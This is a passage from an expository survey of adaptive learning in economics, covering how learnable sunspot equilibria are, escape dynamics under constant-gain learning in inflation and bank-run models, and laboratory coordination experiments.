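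Evans and McGough also argue that the central bank doesn't need a threat. Under learning, people forecast from past data and then decide what to buy and sell. Their decisions determine the price at which markets clear, and they revise their forecasts afterwards. Given their forecasts, only one outcome is possible each year. In the example, if people expect inflation of 1.85%, it will be 1.9%, and their next forecast will be closer to 2%. Inflation returns to the target because the rule reduces people's errors.

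Cochrane also pointed out that nobody could estimate the central bank's response to inflation from data generated by the bounded equilibrium. Evans and McGough reply that people don't need to know this response, because they can forecast inflation by regressing it on what they observe. They add that econometricians could estimate the response from data generated while people were still learning.

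The reply is persuasive only if one accepts that people learn instead of having rational expectations from the start. Evans and McGough concede that Cochrane's argument has merit if people foresee the future perfectly, but they reject that assumption and treat rational expectations as a possible result of learning.

### Doubts about the test

An equilibrium can pass the test even if people would take an extremely long time to reach it. Because year t counts for only 1/t units of notional time, errors shrink roughly in proportion to t^(a − 1). If a is 0.5, halving an error takes four times as much data. If a is 0.9, it takes about a thousand times as much. At the bank, a forecaster who always used the latest count got from 30% to below 20% in eight rounds. Depositors who average their records, starting with ten days' worth and a forecast of 30%, would need about 13,000 days, or more than 35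 years, to get below 20%. By then the bank would have different customers and loans. People could learn faster by giving more weight to recent data, but then their estimates might never settle.

The result also depends on the forecasting rule that the economist assumes, as the case of two or three past values of inflation shows. Evans and McGough note in their 2020 survey that an equilibrium may be learnable with one rule but not with another, even if both rules describe it. People may also use a rule that leaves out a relevant variable. Suppose fertilizer costs affect the farmers' price as much as fuel costs do, and tend to rise by 50 cents whenever fuel rises by a dollar. Farmers who watch only fuel will come to believe that an extra dollar of fuel cost raises the price by 3 dollars. With rational expectations, they would believe that an extra dollar of either cost raises it by 2 dollars.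 Their forecasts are still the best that their rule can give. Economists call this a restricted perceptions equilibrium, and it can be learnable without being a rational expectations equilibrium.

The timing of information also matters. Ascari and colleagues show that their model has exactly one outcome each period if people see current inflation and output only after markets have cleared. If people see them while still forming their forecasts, the model may have no outcome in the early periods, when each new observation changes forecasts a lot.

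Many studies also take a shortcut: they derive equations for the whole economy assuming rational expectations, then replace those expectations with learned forecasts. But the equation that links spending today to expected spending next quarter is derived from people's plans for lifetime spending. Without rational expectations, people might have to forecast their income and interest rates many years ahead to make such plans. Bruce Preston and Stefano Eusepi have developed models in which people make these long-range forecasts. Evans and McGough think the shortcut is often reasonable, but prefer models of individual decisions for judging policy.

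Moll's *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2024) gives a reason to accept these difficulties. In models where households differ in wealth, interest rates depend on how wealth is distributed. To decide on a mortgage, a household with rational expectations would have to forecast that entire distribution. Moll finds this implausible and lists least-squares learning among the promising replacements. But he expects beliefs to be close to the truth only in stable conditions with a long record of past prices. In new situations such as the Covid pandemic or the American housing boom of the 2000s, he argues, even the best econometricians would struggle to learn how prices behave. E-stability describes where beliefs end up after a long period in an unchanging economy, so it is least informative about such episodes.

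## Can people learn to believe in sunspots?

Learning from data ruled out the 40% equilibrium at the bank and the higher rate of inflation in the economy that prints money. It does not always rule out sunspots, even though a meaningless signal seems an odd thing to learn to trust. Woodford showed this in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990), using an overlapping-generations economy like Azariadis's, with an indeterminate steady state. As Evans and McGough summarize his result, people who merely thought that certain signals might help them forecast would learn that the signals did help, and the economy would converge to a sunspot equilibrium.

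### Learning to watch the lamp

The economy with the red and blue lamp shows how this can happen. The lamp turns from red to blue with probability 91.5% and from blue to red with probability 95.1%. Suppose the young know these probabilities but not whether the colour matters. They keep one average of past output under the red lamp and another under the blue, a rule that Evans and Honkapohja call state-contingent averaging.

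Suppose early chance events have left the averages at 1.10 under red and 0.90 under blue. The young work harder under the red lamp because they expect it to turn blue and prices to rise. They produce 1.101 under red and 0.895 under blue, which are slightly further apart than the averages, so the averages move apart. If the averages had been 1.40 and 0.60, output would have been 1.37 and 0.62, and the averages would have moved closer together. They can settle at 1.25 and 0.75, where the forecasts are right.

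People who ignore the lamp keep a single average. Their T-map is the function G, which has a slope of −1.2 at output of 1, so they learn that output is constant. People who watch the lamp cannot learn this, because any small difference between their two averages grows. *On the Local Stability of Sunspot Equilibria Under Adaptive Learning Rules* (1992) distinguishes weak stability from strong stability. An equilibrium is strongly stable only if people can still learn it when their rule contains superfluous terms. Constant output is only weakly stable when people can watch this lamp.

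Learning to follow the lamp could take a very long time. The larger eigenvalue of the T-map at the sunspot equilibrium is 0.92, so halving a small remaining error takes about seven thousand times as much data. When output is close to constant, doubling a small difference between the averages takes more than a hundred million times as much data. Learning would be faster with a lamp that changed colour every period, but doubling a small difference would still take about 30 times as much data.

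### When the signal passes the test

The one-equation model, x(t) = b × E[x(t+1)], gives the general condition. Suppose a signal has two states and keeps its state with probability q. People estimate the average of x in each state, H in one and L in the other. Given their forecasts, x turns out to be

b × [qH + (1 − q)L] in the first state, and b × [(1 − q)H + qL] in the second.

The T-map therefore multiplies the midpoint of the two estimates, (H + L)/2, by b and the gap between them, H − L, by b(2q − 1). A sunspot equilibrium requires 2q − 1 = 1/b, which makes the second multiplier 1, so the eigenvalues of the T-map are b and 1.

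With b = −2 and q = 0.25, suppose people estimate 1.2 and −0.8. The actual outcomes are then 0.6 and −1.4, so the gap is still 2 but the midpoint moves from 0.2 to −0.4. Because the error in the midpoint changes sign, people who average their data correct it, and their estimates approach 1 and −1. If they had started with 3.2 and −2.8, their estimates would have approached 3 and −3. People can therefore learn that the signal matters, but the size of the swings depends on where their beliefs start.

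With b = 2 and q = 0.75, the same initial estimates produce 1.4 and −0.6. The midpoint rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so people raise their estimates, and the error keeps growing. Since sunspot equilibria exist only if b is above 1 or below −1, people can learn them only if b is below −1. Evans and Honkapohja prove this for all two-state signals, including those that last longer in one state than the other. They also show that if b is above 1, people cannot learn the constant equilibrium either.

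The second eigenvalue is exactly 1 only because the equation is linear. In the economy with the lamp, where G is nonlinear, the second eigenvalue is 0.92.

People may also watch a signal with the wrong persistence. With b = −2 and a signal that is equally likely to keep or change its state, the gap between the estimates is multiplied by zero, so people learn to ignore the signal. If the signal keeps its state only 10% of the time, the gap is multiplied by 1.6 and their belief in the signal grows.

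### The same equilibrium in another form

The same swings can also appear to people as a pattern in x itself. They might then forecast with

x(t) = h × x(t−1) + d × e(t),

where e(t) is unpredictable news, such as an unexpected change in the signal. In a sunspot equilibrium h equals 1/b. Both rules then give the same forecasts, so nobody could tell from the forecasts which rule people were using.

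The rules differ when people's estimates are slightly wrong. People forecast x(t+1) before they see x(t), so they apply h twice, and the actual coefficient is b × h². With b = −2, the equilibrium value of h is −0.5. If people believe h is −0.6, the actual coefficient is −0.72, and if they believe h is −0.4, it is −0.32. Either way, their estimate moves further from −0.5. The slope of b × h² at h = 1/b is 2 for any b, so people who use this rule can never learn a sunspot equilibrium. From this, Evans and Honkapohja concluded that only sunspots with a finite number of states could be learnable.

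Evans and McGough (2007), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, overturned that conclusion by changing the forecasting rule again. Suppose people collect all the news in a running index,

s(t) = s(t−1)/b + e(t),

and estimate how x depends on it, using x(t) = a + d × s(t). They expect the index to be s(t)/b next period, so they forecast a + d × s(t)/b. Multiplying by b gives an outcome of b × a + d × s(t). The T-map multiplies a by b and leaves d alone, so its eigenvalues are again b and 1. The news can now take any value. Evans and McGough call this a common factor representation, because x and the index follow the same recursion and the shared part cancels. If people use such rules, and sunspots with a finite number of states are learnable, then all sunspots are.

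This argument still requires an index with exactly the right persistence. Evans and McGough later studied curved equations, where a range of persistence is enough. They found that people can learn to follow some of these signals if b is below −1 and the curve meets mild conditions. They also propose a check for more complicated models. If the straight-line version is indeterminate, and people who ignore sunspots can learn its ordinary equilibrium, then there should be sunspot equilibria that people can learn. They proved this for several kinds of model and conjecture that it holds widely.

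### Which economies are exposed?

In Azariadis's economy, sunspots matter only if people work more when their savings will buy less, which many economists find implausible. *Stable Sunspot Equilibria in a Cash-in-Advance Economy* (Evans, Honkapohja and Marimon, 2004) avoids this assumption. In its model, households live forever and must pay for some goods with cash they already hold, while the government prints money to pay for its purchases. The result depends on how readily households shift work between periods when the reward for working changes.

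If people shift work easily, there are two constant inflation rates, as in the last section's example, and people cannot learn any of the sunspot equilibria near the higher one. If they are reluctant enough to do so, there is one constant inflation rate, and people can learn both that rate and sunspot equilibria near it. Which they learn depends on whether their forecasting rule allows for a sunspot. Studies of individual workers usually find that they are reluctant enough for the second case.

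In one simulation, people began with nearly the same forecast in both states of a signal. They reached an equilibrium where output was 11% higher in one state than in the other, and expected inflation was 20% in one and 186% in the other. With the same preferences, the government could have removed the sunspots by cutting its purchases from 19% to less than about 5% of what households could produce if they worked all the time. With more reluctant households, it would have had to cut its purchases to zero. Evans and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, not to fit any country.

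Results are mostly negative for the best-known business-cycle models, such as those of Benhabib, Farmer and Guo, in which increasing returns allow sunspots to drive the economy. Evans and McGough (2002), in *Indeterminacy and the Stability Puzzle in Non-Convex Economies*, found learnable sunspots in a general family of equations that includes such models. But when they restricted the coefficients to values that the standard models imply, they found no learnable sunspots under one assumption about what people observe, and under another they found them in only a very small part of the indeterminate region.

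Duffy and Xiao (2003), in *Instability of sunspot equilibria in real business cycles under adaptive learning*, found that the restrictions economists had placed on preferences and technology in real business cycle models led to equilibria that were indeterminate but always unstable under learning. *Instability of Sunspot Equilibria in Real Business Cycle Models* (2017) examined three prominent models in which people forecast far into the future and found that their sunspot equilibria were also generally unstable. Learning therefore does not explain how people would have come to follow the sunspots in these models.

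The answer is less clear for economies where policy changes from time to time. Branch, Davig and McGough (2007), in *Adaptive Learning in Regime-Switching Models*, consider a central bank that switches at random between interest-rate rules. If the rules satisfy a long-run version of the Taylor principle, there is only one equilibrium in which outcomes depend on the current rule but not earlier ones. But there may be others in which outcomes also depend on last period's rule, and these can include sunspots.

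If people know how the economy depends on its own past and estimate only averages, they can learn these other equilibria when the long-run principle holds. If they also have to estimate the dependence on the past, they cannot, for much the same reason that people could not learn h. Branch and colleagues regard the second case as closer to what an econometrician would do, and conclude that only one equilibrium passes the test. Their conclusion depends on how well they can justify that choice of forecasting rule.

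### Sunspots where the equilibrium is unique

A simple forecasting rule can also create sunspot-like swings in a determinate model. Branch, McGough and Zhu (2022), in *Statistical sunspots*, start from

x(t) = b × E[x(t+1)] + z(t),

where b is between 0 and 1 and z is a persistent shock to fundamentals that people do not observe. With an unlimited record of x, people could work out z, and the economy would reach its only rational expectations equilibrium. Real forecasters have limited records and prefer simple rules. Suppose they use only last period's value and a persistent signal s(t) that has no connection with fundamentals:

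x(t) = h × x(t−1) + d × s(t).

This rule omits z and so cannot capture all the persistence in x. If people give the signal a little weight, their forecasts pass some of its persistence on to x. The signal then helps to predict x in a regression, but only because people use it. If b is large enough, the estimated weight is larger than the one people used, so the weight grows.

In one of their examples, b is 0.9, z keeps 75% of its value each period, the signal keeps 80%, and new shocks to both are equally large. If people ignore the signal, they learn an h of about 0.98. If they then give the signal a weight of 0.01, the data support a weight of about 0.011. The weight can't settle until it reaches 0.53, and by then h has fallen to 0.86. Because the signal has no meaning of its own, the weight can also settle at −0.53, depending on people's starting beliefs.

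Branch and colleagues call the signal a statistical sunspot. It creates restricted perceptions equilibria, like that of the farmers who watched only fuel costs. These equilibria exist only if z is persistent enough and b is above 1/(1 + f(1 − f)), where f is the signal's persistence. Since f(1 − f) is at most 0.25, b must be above 0.8. That is a strong response to expectations, but it may be realistic for share prices, which depend heavily on what people expect to sell their shares for. For some values of b and the two persistences, people's estimates circle the sunspot equilibrium without settling on it.

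The sunspot can make the economy more stable than it would be if people used the same simple rule but ignored the signal. In the example, the variance of x is about 41.8 if they ignore it, 23.2 with the statistical sunspot, and 21.6 with rational expectations. People attribute to the signal some of the persistence they would otherwise attribute to past values of x, so shocks fade sooner. Branch and colleagues apply the idea to monetary policy and find that a central bank may do best by steering people towards the sunspot equilibrium.

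Competent forecasters might notice the persistent errors their rule leaves and add more past values to it. The sunspot equilibrium in this example still exists with as many as 50 past values, although its fluctuations become more like those under rational expectations. A person who discovered the true law of motion while everyone else kept the simple rule would also gain little. In all the cases that Branch and colleagues examined, this would reduce the average squared forecast error by no more than about 5% of the variance of x.

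### How much does learnability settle?

Economists adopted learnability partly to choose among equilibria, but sunspots show its limits. If b is below −1, constant output is learnable when people ignore the signal, and a sunspot equilibrium is learnable when they watch it. In the straight-line model, swings of every size are learnable. Learnability also does not depend on welfare, so equilibria with very unstable inflation can be learnable. Whether an equilibrium is learnable can also depend on the form of people's forecasting rule or on whether they see current output, and economists rarely observe either.

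Evans and McGough accept that learnability has to be checked model by model. But they think it is better to study several equilibria than to rule them out by assumption, because the market distortions that produce them are plausible. They argue that the learnability test removes equilibria that people could not plausibly reach, and that the remaining ones must fit particular patterns in the data.

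In the one-equation model, for example, the correlation between x in one period and the next is 1/b in a sunspot equilibrium. Sunspots are learnable only if b is below −1, which makes the correlation negative, so good periods tend to be followed immediately by bad ones. Real booms and recessions usually last for several quarters, so learnable sunspots of this kind could not explain them alone. Sunspots that could produce long booms need b above 1, and people cannot learn those. Statistical sunspots, however, can be both persistent and learnable.

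The test is also more reliable when it rejects an equilibrium than when it accepts one. In the one-equation model with b above 1, sunspots fail under all three forecasting rules, because people learning the average level of x push it further from equilibrium whenever they misjudge it. With b below −1, sunspots pass only if people watch a suitable signal and use a suitable rule. An economist who claims that a sunspot moved an economy therefore needs evidence, for example from surveys or experiments, of how people made their forecasts.

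## What happens when people never stop learning?

Someone who averages all her data gives the thousandth observation a weight of one in a thousand, so in time her beliefs hardly move. That is sensible only if the thing she is estimating never changes. If she suspects that it does, for example because a bank is gaining new customers, she will want to forget old data. The simplest way to do this is constant-gain learning:

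new estimate = old estimate + c × (latest observation − old estimate).

The gain c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An observation from k days ago has a weight of c × (1 − c)^k, so with c = 0.05, observations from the last two weeks carry about half of the total weight in the estimate.

Eusepi and Preston (2023), in *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning*, link the gain to the Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. If an average drifts randomly each day by about a twentieth of the size of the noise in each observation, the best fixed gain is about 0.05. Williams (2018), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, adds that constant-gain rules also forecast well when people have the wrong model of the economy.

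Depositors learn much faster when they gradually forget old data. Those who began with ten days of records and a forecast of 30% needed about 13,000 days of averaging to get below 20%. With a constant gain of 0.05, they need about 140 days if the noise in the daily counts cancels out.

But each day's noise now moves the estimate as much as it did at the start, so the estimate never settles. Suppose the weather typically moves the farmers' price by a dollar in either direction. With a gain of 0.05, the price they expect keeps moving around $6, typically about 13 cents away. With a gain of 0.2, the typical distance is 28 cents.

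### How beliefs escape from an equilibrium

On average, beliefs still move towards a learnable equilibrium. Williams calls this average movement the mean dynamics. It follows the same equation as E-stability, except that each observation advances notional time by the gain, c, however long the record is. As the gain shrinks, the probability that beliefs are close to the equilibrium approaches one. For any fixed gain, though, an unusual run of shocks can carry beliefs far from the equilibrium. Economists call this an escape.

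At the bank, suppose depositors update their estimate p of the share withdrawing by

p(t+1) = p(t) + c × (g(p(t)) + noise − p(t)),

where the noise averages zero and has variance s². The starting beliefs from which learning leads to an equilibrium are called its basin of attraction, which here means everything below 40% for the calm equilibrium and everything above it for the run. To turn calm into a run, the noise has to push the estimate past 40% against the average pull.

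The pull is weak. Where it is strongest, at an estimate of about 23%, the average count is only 1.5 points below the estimate. But the noise has to overcome it for a long time. The chance that the noise averages at least a over N days is roughly exp(−N × a²/(2s²)). The least unlikely way out is for the noise to average twice the pull at every point, so that the estimate climbs as fast as it would normally fall. Multiplying the chances along the whole climb gives roughly

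exp(−2B/(c × s²)),

where the barrier B is the area between the reaction map and the diagonal, from the equilibrium to 40%. It is 0.002925 from 10% and 0.01146 from 90%, where the pull is stronger and the distance longer.

The expected time before an escape therefore grows with exp(2B/(c × s²)). If s is 0.2, this factor is:

| Gain | Escape from 10% | Escape from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 19 | about 95,000 |
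| 0.025 | about 350 | about 9 billion |

Halving the gain squares the factor, because each day's noise then moves the estimate half as far and the run of luck has to last twice as long.

These numbers are leading factors, and each multiplies a length of time to give a duration. That length of time depends much less on the gain, and a standard approximation puts it at very roughly 500 to 700 days when the gain is 0.05. The example also ignores that a real count cannot go below zero or above 100%.

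Both equilibria are learnable, so E-stability does not rule out either one. But when the gain is 0.05, the process spends about 4,000 times as long near 90% as near 10%, and this ratio grows without limit as the gain shrinks. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, used this kind of reasoning to select one equilibrium in games that have several.

That answer probably deserves little weight for an actual bank. It depends on the noise in the counts, which doesn't affect whether an equilibrium is learnable. If the counts were half as noisy whenever the estimate was below 40%, the factor for escaping from 10% would be about 120,000 instead of 19, and the two equilibria would be about equally durable. Escapes are also so slow that over a few years the starting point matters far more than the long-run shares.

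Williams proves a general version for people who estimate several numbers. If the gain is small, the logarithm of the expected escape time is about a constant plus S divided by the gain, where S measures how unlikely even the most likely escape path is. The sharpest form of the result assumes that shocks are bounded, and a low enough bound would rule out escapes altogether. When beliefs do escape, they almost certainly stay close to the most likely path, so an escape can look deliberate even though chance started it.

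### A government that learns from its own policy

In a 1999 book, Thomas Sargent used escapes to explain the fall in American inflation. Cho, Williams and Sargent worked out the mathematics in *Escaping Nash Inflation* (2002). In their model, unemployment averages 5% whatever the average rate of inflation, but it falls by one point for each point that inflation exceeds what the public expected. The public understands the government's policy, so the only surprises come from small errors in controlling inflation.

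The government doesn't know any of this. It fits a straight line relating unemployment to inflation, then chooses the inflation rate it thinks will minimize the sum of their squares. Suppose it believes unemployment equals 10 minus inflation. It then aims for 5% inflation and expects 5% unemployment, which is what it gets. When inflation accidentally comes out at 5.3%, unemployment averages 4.7%, because nobody expected the extra 0.3 points. The data fit the line, so the government has no reason to change its mind.

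But the line is wrong about policies the government has never tried. It implies that zero inflation would bring 10% unemployment, when in fact the public would come to expect zero inflation and unemployment would stay at 5%. Cho and colleagues call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a game theory term for an equilibrium in which beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be false about what doesn't. The government could discover its mistake only by varying inflation, and its mistaken belief gives it no reason to do so. The bank's self-confirming predictions involve no such false theory.

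If the government averages all its data, inflation stays near 5%. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, a lecture in an online economics course that Sargent co-founded, simulates a version in which the government also looks at past inflation and unemployment, with a constant gain of 0.025. Inflation starts near 5%, drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time and then creeps back up before falling again. It is below 2% in 77% of the 1,000 periods.

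An escape can begin without a large shock, when accidental inflation happens to coincide several times with chance rises in unemployment and the estimated trade-off weakens. If the government came to estimate unemployment as 7.5 minus half of inflation, it would cut inflation to 3%. The public would expect the cut and unemployment would stay near 5%, so the new data would suggest that lower inflation does not raise unemployment. The government would then estimate a still weaker trade-off and cut further, until inflation was near zero. Inflation can't stay there, because accidental inflation still lowers unemployment. In time the government mistakes this short-run trade-off for a lasting one and lets inflation rise.

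Sudden changes in this model happen when a false theory is briefly corrected. They are not switches between equilibria, as in the bank example, because the model has only one equilibrium. Williams shows why the false theory matters using a monopolist who is learning how price affects demand. If shocks to costs and demand are correlated, the firm thinks its customers are twice as sensitive to price as they are, and charges 3.33 instead of the best price of 5. Occasionally, chance events lead the firm to correct its estimate, and the price jumps towards 5 before drifting back. If the shocks are independent, the firm's theory is correct, and simulations lasting up to millions of periods produced no jump of that size.

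### Does this explain the American disinflation?

In the inflation model, the exponential formula is little help in predicting how often escapes happen. Cho and colleagues put S at about 0.0005 for a government that uses only current inflation, so with a gain of 0.02 the exponential factor is only 1.03. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a lecture on their paper, finds that the first escape takes 77 periods on average with that gain, and about 400 with a gain of 0.005. With a gain of 0.02, the government aims for inflation above 4% in only a tenth of periods, so it is seldom near the equilibrium. The exponential factor becomes important only for gains of around 0.0002. The theory predicts the direction of escapes better, since every simulated escape led to low inflation.

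Cho and colleagues also found that escapes happen more often if the government uses past data as well. Williams later corrected the rate they had calculated for this case, but simulations support the finding.

These simulations imply that the government has to discount old data quickly for escapes to be frequent. If a period is a quarter of a year, a gain of 0.02 gives half the weight to the last eight or nine years, and the first escape comes after about 19 years. A gain of 0.005 gives half the weight to the last 35 years, and the first escape takes about a century on average. Yet the underlying economy in the model never changes, so the government is wrong to suspect that it does.

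The government's behaviour is also slightly inconsistent, because it discounts old data as if the trade-off might change but sets policy as if its latest estimate will hold forever. This inconsistency affects the result. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, governments that explicitly allowed for drift in the trade-off escaped once and then stayed near zero inflation, apparently for good.

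A bigger problem is that lowering inflation does not raise unemployment in the model, because the public sees the change coming. In the United States, unemployment rose above 10% in 1982 as inflation fell. The public evidently did not foresee the disinflation, or did not believe in it.

Martin Ellison and Tony Yates extended the model in 2007 to explain why inflation became less volatile as well as lower. In their version, an escape is more likely when there are few shocks that policy can offset. According to QuantEcon, however, inflation fell between 1980 and 1982, when shocks were unusually large, so the calm of the mid-1980s came too late to explain the fall.

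A simpler explanation is that the Federal Reserve may have come to accept the argument, made by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps in the late 1960s, that the trade-off could not last. Another is that it may have had a chairman who disliked inflation more. Sargent's model shows that a central bank could have reached the same policy through its own flawed statistics, but a simulation that resembles history cannot establish that the Federal Reserve did.

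### Recurrent hyperinflation

Escapes can also lead to disaster. In the earlier example of a government that prints money, people can learn an inflation rate of 25% but not one of 100%, and if they expect more than 100%, inflation keeps rising. With a constant gain, a run of bad shocks can push expectations above 100%.

Marcet and Nicolini (2003), in *Recurrent Hyperinflations and Learning*, use this mechanism to explain why several countries had repeated hyperinflations in the 1980s. People in their model average past data in calm times but switch to a constant gain when forecast errors become large. When inflation explodes, the government stops it by fixing the exchange rate, which brings expectations back down. If the government keeps printing as much money as before, another explosion can follow.

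How often this happens depends heavily on government spending. When the government in the example needs goods worth 10, the two equilibrium inflation rates are 25% and 100%. When it needs 13, they are 45% and 73%, so expectations have a shorter distance to move and the barrier is about a nineteenth as high. With the same gain and noise, if the escape factor is 2 at the higher spending, it is about 400,000 at the lower. Spending therefore largely determines whether a country is at risk of exploding inflation, though the timing of any explosion is random.

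Under perfect foresight, by contrast, if inflation in the same economy starts at 30%, it rises to 33%, 37% and 42% in the next three years and levels off at 100%, so it never explodes. Evans and McGough conclude in their survey that the learning model fits the recurring South American episodes well, while the rational version's implications conflict with the facts.

However, when Marcet and Nicolini (2005) took money growth as given and estimated it as a regime-switching process, models with rational expectations and models with learning both explained money and prices very well. Learning seems to matter more for explaining why money growth accelerates when the government's financing needs have not changed than for explaining how prices follow money.

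*The Conquest of South American Inflation*, by Sargent, Williams and Zha, estimates a model in which inflation can rise because governments print money to finance deficits or because expectations have escaped. The causes differed a lot between episodes, but changes in the size and volatility of deficits accounted for most of the hyperinflations and stabilizations. The main exception was Peru, where a reform seems to have lowered inflation expectations without fixing the budget, as in Marcet and Nicolini's model.

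### Is the theory too flexible?

Eusepi and Preston list the standard complaints about models of this kind, which are that economists can choose the gain and the forecasting rule to fit the facts, and that the people in the models make errors they could have predicted. One remedy is to allow only rules that forecast nearly as well as possible within the model. Marcet and Nicolini do this and argue that their model can still be proved wrong. Another remedy is to choose the rule that best matches the forecasts people report in surveys. Eusepi and Preston think these forecasts support adaptive learning.

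Learning can also remove the need for other assumptions. Fabio Milani estimated a New Keynesian model in 2007 and found, according to Evans and McGough, that it fitted better with learning than with rational expectations. With learning, the model also no longer needed consumers' habits or prices tied to past inflation to explain why inflation and output change so slowly. Lubik and Schorfheide's evidence that US policy was indeterminate before 1979 comes mainly from this same persistence. They checked whether habits and past inflation could explain it instead, but not whether learning could.

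## What do people coordinate on in the laboratory?

Economists who study learning usually have to assume a forecasting rule, and their results often depend on the rule. In a laboratory they can observe how people forecast. The experimenter sets up a small economy with known equilibria, pays participants for accurate forecasts or profits, and records which equilibrium they reach, if any.

### When high forecasts raise the price

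In 2009 Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra compared two markets that both have an equilibrium price of 60. Groups of six people forecast the price for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. One market worked like the farmers' market, where a high average forecast lowers the price. The other worked like a market for shares, where people pay more if they expect a high price. Apart from small random shocks, the price there was

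(average forecast + 3)/1.05.

In the market like the farmers', the price reached 60 within a few periods. In the share market, it usually swung slowly above and below 60 and had not settled by the end. Participants in the share market still agreed with each other almost from the start, but on the wrong price.

The size of the errors explains the difference. If everyone in the share market expects 80, the price is 79.05, so everyone is nearly right and has little reason to change. If everyone in the other market expects 80, the price is 40.95, and anyone who had forecast a low price would have done better. In the share market, almost any forecast is nearly right if everyone makes it, although only 60 is exactly right.

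People could in principle learn the equilibrium in both markets, because the slopes of the two T-maps are about 0.95 and −0.95, both below 1. But with a slope of about 0.95, someone who averages past prices needs about two million times as much data to halve an error, so 50 periods are far too few. Many participants also extrapolated recent trends instead of simply averaging past prices, and this carried the price past 60 each time it came back.

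Trend-following can also produce bubbles. In a 2008 experiment by Hommes and others, participants forecast the next period's share price before they knew the current one. Prices in most groups rose far above the fundamental value of 60, sometimes to more than ten times that value, before they crashed.

Real traders also have to decide how much to buy, so experimenters have compared people who only forecast, people who only choose quantities, and people who do both. If everyone were perfectly rational, all three tasks would lead to the same constant price, but none of the markets converged to it reliably. Prices were most stable when people only forecast, though they drifted slowly upward. When people did both, bubbles and crashes were frequent and large. Forecasting experiments may therefore understate how unstable such markets can be.

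### Interest rates and messages

A central bank can weaken the feedback from forecasts to outcomes. In 2021 Tiziana Assenza, Heemeijer, Hommes and Domenico Massaro published an experiment in which participants forecast inflation and output in a New Keynesian economy. When the interest rate rose by one point for each point of inflation, inflation could settle at a level unrelated to the target or explode. When the rate rose by 1.5 points, inflation usually came back to the target, though sometimes only after long swings.

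This agrees with the third section's condition for a unique equilibrium, since any constant rate of inflation is self-fulfilling if the interest rate responds one-for-one to inflation and not at all to output. But if people's forecasts chase trends, the response may need to be stronger than the condition requires, because the condition assumes rational expectations.

Messages can help too, and simple ones seem to work best. Oleksiy Kryvtsov and Luba Petersen reported in 2021 that forecasts became less volatile when the experimenters told participants how the interest rate had just changed, even though they already knew this. Projections of future interest rates had less consistent effects. In another forecasting experiment, Petersen found that the benefits of giving people a piece of information to focus on soon faded as they learned. A message that works in a one-hour session may therefore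 lose its effect if a central bank repeats it for years.

### How many depositors have to wait?

Jasmina Arifovic, Janet Hua Jiang and Yiping Xu (2013) had groups of ten people play depositors who repeatedly chose between withdrawing and waiting. Nobody needed cash early, so any run was purely a failure to coordinate. The experimenters varied the minimum share of depositors who had to wait to make waiting pay more than withdrawing. Groups stayed close to the equilibrium without a run when this share was about half or less, and ended in a run when it was about 80% or more. In between, results differed from group to group and were hard to predict.

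The theory alone would not predict this pattern, because both equilibria exist in every version of the game. In Diamond's example of a bank, waiting pays better only if at least 44 of the 75 depositors who can wait do so. That is 59%, close to the range where the laboratory groups became unpredictable, although the payoffs differed.

Sunspots matter most when waiting to withdraw is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, because otherwise people have little reason to watch a signal. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) cites an experiment by Arifovic and Jiang, which found that random announcements may affect bank runs only when people are very uncertain about what others will do.

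### Teaching people to follow a sunspot

Marimon, Sunder and Spear (1992), in *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility*, tried to produce a sunspot equilibrium in an overlapping-generations economy like Azariadis's. Prices could stay constant or alternate between two levels, and a coloured square blinked on the participants' screens. The square alone did not start a cycle. In a training phase, the experimenters made prices alternate by secretly changing the number of people in each generation, and matched the colours to the changes. Prices kept alternating after the changes stopped, though the swings were smaller and faded towards the end. The sessions were too short to show whether the cycle would have lasted.

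In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) used a market with a high-price and a low-price equilibrium. Each equilibrium was better for some traders and worse for others, so the group had no obvious favourite. Before trading, participants saw a random public announcement. It coordinated them when it forecast a high or a low price, but not when it forecast "sunshine" or "rain", because they had no shared understanding of what sunshine meant for the price.

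Whether prices followed the announcement also depended on how people traded. In a call market, traders submit their orders without seeing anyone else's, and a single price then clears the market. Prices followed the announcement in every call market session. In a double auction, traders see bids and offers as they arrive, so they no longer need the announcement to guess what others are offering. Prices followed the announcement in fewer than half of the double auction sessions.

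Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, asked whether people would follow a signal even if it cost them money. They ran 12 sessions with six people each, 72 in all, at Chapman University in California. Each participant managed a firm that was more productive when the other firms employed more workers. The economy had three constant equilibria:

| Workers per firm | Profit per period | Learnable? |
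|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 3.125 | Yes |
| 12.54 | Between the other two | No |
| 16 | 8 | Yes |

In each of 50 periods, participants saw an announcement that either "low" or "high" employment was forecast, and then made their own forecast of the average employment of the other firms. The computer hired the number of workers that was best for each participant's forecast. The instructions explained that the announcements were random and could be wrong. Because a high announcement was more likely to persist than a low one, an economy that followed the announcements perfectly would earn about 6.05 per firm in the long run, a quarter less than one that stayed in the high equilibrium.

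According to the theory of learning, people could learn to stay in the high equilibrium, stay in the low one, or switch between them with the announcements, depending on their starting beliefs. The experimenters tried to influence these beliefs with six practice periods, in which they secretly set the other firms' employment to match the announcements.

In six sessions, participants earned their firm's profits. Four of these groups followed the announcements closely, one appeared to settle in the high equilibrium, and one appeared to settle in the low equilibrium. In the other six sessions, participants earned money for accurate forecasts, so neither equilibrium paid better. Five of these groups followed the announcements and one settled in the low equilibrium. Average earnings were $15.62 when pay depended on profits and $18.50 when it depended on accuracy.

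These results fit the theory, since all three outcomes it allowed occurred and no group settled at 12.54. But the theory could not predict which outcome each group would reach. Two of the groups paid by profits began to ignore the announcements after about the twelfth period. Ten high announcements in a row followed. In one group, forecasts rose past the middle equilibrium during that stretch and stayed high even when the next announcements were low. In the other, forecasts were slightly lower, so employment fell short of the forecasts and the group drifted to the low equilibrium.

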